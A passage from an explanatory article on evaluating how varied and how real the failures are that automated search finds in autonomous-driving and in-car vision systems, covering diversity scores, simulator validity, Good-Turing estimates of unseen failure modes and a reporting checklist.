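Some of that correlation may come from the sizes of the sets, because a hundred roads will usually fill more cells than ten and produce more kinds of driving. The researchers also name summing as one of the two most effective ways to combine the distances between roads. Among sets of the same size, the sum is the average distance multiplied by a constant, so the two correlate equally well with driving. The sum can therefore correlate better than the average only if the analysis mixes sizes, though the researchers may have preferred it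 for other reasons. A reviewer should look for the correlation among sets of equal size.

Even when the correlation across sets is strong, each set can also contain many redundant tests. *Coverage-Guided Road Selection and Prioritization for Efficient Testing in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) points out that many roads in the collections developers replay produce nearly the same driving behavior.

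### Do varied tests find more faults?

A diverse set of driving scenarios may still contain few failures. Neelofar and Aleti (2024), in *Towards Reliable AI*, compared diversity scores with the number of failures in two existing collections of driving tests, which had 28,964 and 5,639 scenarios. They drew 30 samples of 2,500 scenarios from each collection, choosing them so that failures made up between 5 and 75 per cent of each sample.

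Some of the scores come from a two-dimensional map of the scenarios that separates failures from safe runs as much as possible.

| Score | Correlation with the number of failures |
|---|---|
| Area of the map where failures dominate | Very high in both collections |
| Area covered by all scenarios | Very low in both |
| Share of the possible area covered | Moderate, not statistically significant |
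| Distance between scenarios | Moderate to high, not always significant |
| Shannon index (variety and evenness of feature values) | Strongly positive in one collection, negative in the other |
| Standard deviation; compression distance | None, or not significant |

The best result follows almost directly from how the failure area is defined. A region counts towards that area only if it contains more failures than safe runs. Raising the number of failures in a sample from 125 to 1,875, and cutting the safe runs from 2,375 to 625, therefore makes more of the map count, even if the failures are no more varied.

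The weak results are also hard to interpret. Neelofar and Aleti varied the number of failures rather than the variety of the tests, so they did not measure whether a more varied set finds more faults. A tester with a few thousand stored runs can measure this directly by drawing many sets of 50 scenarios, scoring the variety of the inputs in each, and counting the types of failure each set contains. If the score and the count are unrelated, the score does not help predict how many types of failure a set contains in that system.

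Scoring inputs and outcomes separately can also miss which outcomes occur with which inputs. Suppose two test sets each include rain, dry weather, late braking and bad swerves. In one set, the car brakes late only in rain and swerves badly only in dry weather. In the other, both faults occur in both kinds of weather. Counting weather and faults separately gives both sets the same score, but the first has two combinations of weather and fault and the second has four. *Causality-aware Safety Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) makes this criticism of existing scores and proposes rewarding tests that reveal new links between scenarios, driving commands and violations.

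### Is a narrow result due to the search or the system?

A search may return one kind of failure because it has collapsed onto that kind and misses others, or because the system has one main weakness. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* ran the same search against two planners that drive from camera images, SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive, and used a fixed geometric rule to sort the attacks into six types. The attacks on SparseDrive included cut-ins, head-on approaches and sudden braking in front of the car, while those on DiffusionDrive were mostly cut-ins, with almost no head-on approaches.

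The researchers attribute the narrow result to a weakness in DiffusionDrive, not to a lack of diversity in the search. They support this by retraining each planner on 50 of the generated scenes and measuring its collision rate on NeuroNCAP, a separate benchmark.

| Planner | Before retraining | Retrained on its own scenes | Retrained on the other planner's scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SparseDrive | 28.0% | 12.2% | 15.7% |
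| DiffusionDrive | 37.5% | 19.2% | 30.8% |

Each planner improved most on scenes from the search against it, so the search found weaknesses specific to each. But this doesn't explain the missing head-on attacks. Before retraining, DiffusionDrive crashed in 57 per cent of NeuroNCAP's frontal episodes, which involve oncoming vehicles. It also scored lower on them than SparseDrive (3.2 against 3.7 out of 5). DiffusionDrive is therefore vulnerable to oncoming vehicles, and the search largely missed this weakness.

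Two features of the search may explain this. Rendering video for every attempt would have taken too long, so the researchers attacked a fast substitute built from part of the planner. On recorded driving data, DiffusionDrive's substitute predicted only 54 per cent of the real planner's collisions. The search also filled an archive of 25 cells for each traffic scene but kept only the attack that came closest to the car. If cut-ins always come slightly closer than head-on approaches, this rule discards every head-on approach in the archive.

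A reviewer could ask for the attack types in all the filled cells. The researchers could also test DiffusionDrive on the head-on scenes they had already rendered for SparseDrive. If it crashed in those scenes, the gap would be due to the search.

### Are the failures real?

When the researchers ran the real planners on the finished scenes, SparseDrive hit the attacking car in 32 of its 50 scenes and DiffusionDrive in 26 of 50. The other scenes can still be useful for training, but a tester measuring how varied the failures are should count failure types only among the crashes.

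Some crashes in the simulator are impossible to avoid. Li, Sifakis and colleagues argue in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) that most methods for generating critical tests ignore what the vehicle can physically do, and so reject cars unfairly. To exclude unavoidable crashes, the two-planner study looked for an escape route that began after a one-second reaction delay and stayed at least 4 metres from the attacker. It discarded the 15 per cent of attacks that had no such route.

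Other failures come from the simulator. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) treats a failure as valid only if it occurs in all three simulators it uses. This removes many failures caused by one simulator's physics or graphics, but simulators can share a flaw. Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, find that existing simulators concentrate on realistic graphics, while the other vehicles follow simple rules or replay recorded paths. If three simulators have equally unrealistic traffic, a failure could occur in all of them that would never happen on a road.

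The most direct check is to recreate the scenes in reality. In *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding*, Sorokin and Friedl (2026) did this for systems that describe what a camera sees inside a car, such as whether the driver is wearing a seat belt. Their search changes rendered scenes to make the system give wrong answers. They picked 53 rendered scenes at random from both passing and failing tests and rebuilt them in a real vehicle with three volunteers, real objects and a baby doll. Three independent annotators judged by majority vote that every photograph showed the same situation as its rendered version.

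The researchers then gave both versions to a BMW prototype and compared its answers on 12 features. In 89 per cent of comparisons, the answers were both right or both wrong. The researchers call this the validity rate, but it is not the share of failures that also occurred in reality. The 53 pairs and 12 features give 636 comparisons, and in about 70 of them one answer was right and the other wrong. The rate would still be 89 per cent if the system had made 35 mistakes only on rendered images, 35 only on photographs, and none on both.

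The disagreements were rare for the driver's emotion, gender and phone (about 2 per cent), but the system often misjudged luggage on the back seat and a black seat belt over a black shirt. A failure mode that involves luggage therefore needs more confirmation than one that involves a phone. For each failure mode, a tester should report how many of the failing scenes, and how many of the passing ones, failed in reality.

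### How much remains unseen?

A list of confirmed failures can still be incomplete. If the failures are independent random draws from the failure distribution, the tester can estimate how much is missing from the number of modes that appear only once. This is the Good-Turing estimate, named after the statisticians I. J. Good and Alan Turing:

$$\text{unseen share} \approx \frac{f_1}{n},$$

where $n$ is the number of failures and $f_1$ is the number of modes seen exactly once.

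Suppose a tester collects 40 failures. Three modes account for 20, 10 and 7 of them, and three other modes appear once each. The estimate is 3/40, so unseen modes account for roughly 7.5 per cent of the failure probability. The reasoning is that if the tester sets aside each failure in turn, three of the 40 have a mode that doesn't appear among the other 39. Because the order of independent draws is arbitrary, about 3 in 40 is a reasonable estimate of the chance that the next failure will have a new mode.

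The estimate is slightly too high on average, by less than one percentage point for 40 failures, but random error matters more. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that the expected squared error in the worst case is about $0.61/n$ for $n$ failures. With 40 failures, the typical error could be as large as 12 percentage points, and reducing it to 1.2 points takes about 4,000 failures. An estimate of zero doesn't prove that every mode has been found, because 40 draws have a 67 per cent chance of missing a mode that holds 1 per cent of the failure probability.

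The 7.5 per cent is a share of probability, which could consist of one fairly common mode or 75 rare ones. The estimate also depends on how the tester sorts the failures. If every failure has its own category, the estimate is 100 per cent.

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied this method to fuzzing, which tests software with large numbers of automatically generated inputs. Böhme borrowed it from ecology, where researchers use it to estimate how many animals belong to species they have not yet caught.

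The calculation breaks down for an adaptive search because each test depends on earlier results. If a solver converges on one crash and returns 1,000 near-copies, no mode appears exactly once, so the estimate is zero even if the solver has missed every other mode. If an archive keeps one failure per cell and each cell counts as a mode, every mode appears exactly once, so the estimate is 100 per cent regardless of the system being tested.

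Even when the sampler's settings are fixed, the estimate describes only the process that produced the sample, as *NOVA* (2026), a paper on AI-driven discovery, explains. If the sample comes from a trained diffusion model, the estimate gives the share of the model's output that belongs to unseen modes. It would not count a mode that the model never learned to produce.

Böhme found that the estimates still worked reasonably well for AFL, a fuzzer that adapts to its results. Over a total of 8.2 months of testing on six programs, the estimates' errors shrank as the number of tests grew. But that result doesn't apply to a solver that settles on one kind of crash. In *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) later analysed adaptive bias, where the chance of finding a particular error rises as the fuzzer learns, and developed new estimators to deal with it.

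A tester can check whether an adaptive search missed any failure modes by comparing its list with failures from a separate direct Monte Carlo sample. If that sample contains 40 failures and three of them match no mode on the list, the missing modes account for about 7.5 per cent of the failure probability, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 2 to 20 per cent. The check works for any search method, provided the tester did not use the separate sample to build the list. The obstacle is the number of runs needed, which would be about 72 million to collect 40 failures from the simulated lunar lander.

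Safe runs are a poor substitute for such a sample. Li and colleagues tested eight open autopilots and found that, for most of them, avoiding a difficult cut-in did not guarantee avoiding an easier one, and completing a manoeuvre did not guarantee being able to complete it from every point along the way. A gap in an archive may therefore contain failures even if all the scenarios around it are safe.

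### Was the comparison fair?

A claim about diversity is usually that one search found more varied failures than another. The two searches should have the same simulation budget, including any runs used for training. Sorokin and Friedl's comparison with random testing shows how the budgets can end up unequal. When the system under test was Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash and the task was writing captions, their search completed 167 tests on average and random testing completed 113.

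In captioning, the search's failures covered 86 per cent of the failure clusters, against 24 per cent for random testing. But the search also found many more failures, about 97 against 31 under one of the thresholds, and a larger number of failures tends to raise coverage by itself. When the task was to answer fixed questions, both methods found plenty of failures and covered every cluster for all three publicly available models. Comparing equal-sized random subsets of each method's failures would show how much of the search's advantage in captioning comes from variety.

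Sorokin and Friedl did avoid judging their search by the score it was built to maximise, which is another common problem. The search rewarded differences between scene features, such as the position of a suitcase, but they measured diversity afterwards with clusters based on CLIP, a neural network that turns images into lists of numbers. The clusters could still reflect differences that don't matter to an engineer, but the search could not optimise for the clusters directly.

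Each search also needs several runs with different random seeds. If two equally good searches each find a second failure mode in half of their runs, a tester who runs each search once has a 50 per cent chance of seeing one appear better than the other. The search itself must be repeated. The two-planner study used three seeds for retraining, which shows how much the retraining varied but not whether another search would have found the same types of attack.

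### Reporting checklist

A published set of failures should come with:

- the definition of failure, the disturbance model and the versions of the system and simulator
- the number of simulations, including training, and the number of independent searches
- the rule for sorting failures into modes, and the number of failures in each
- the formula and settings of every diversity score, with results for sets of equal size
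- any features or scores that the search itself used to encourage variety
- the number of failures that were avoidable, and the number that recurred in another simulator or in reality
- the share of a separate random sample of failures that matches no mode on the list, or a statement that no such sample was available.
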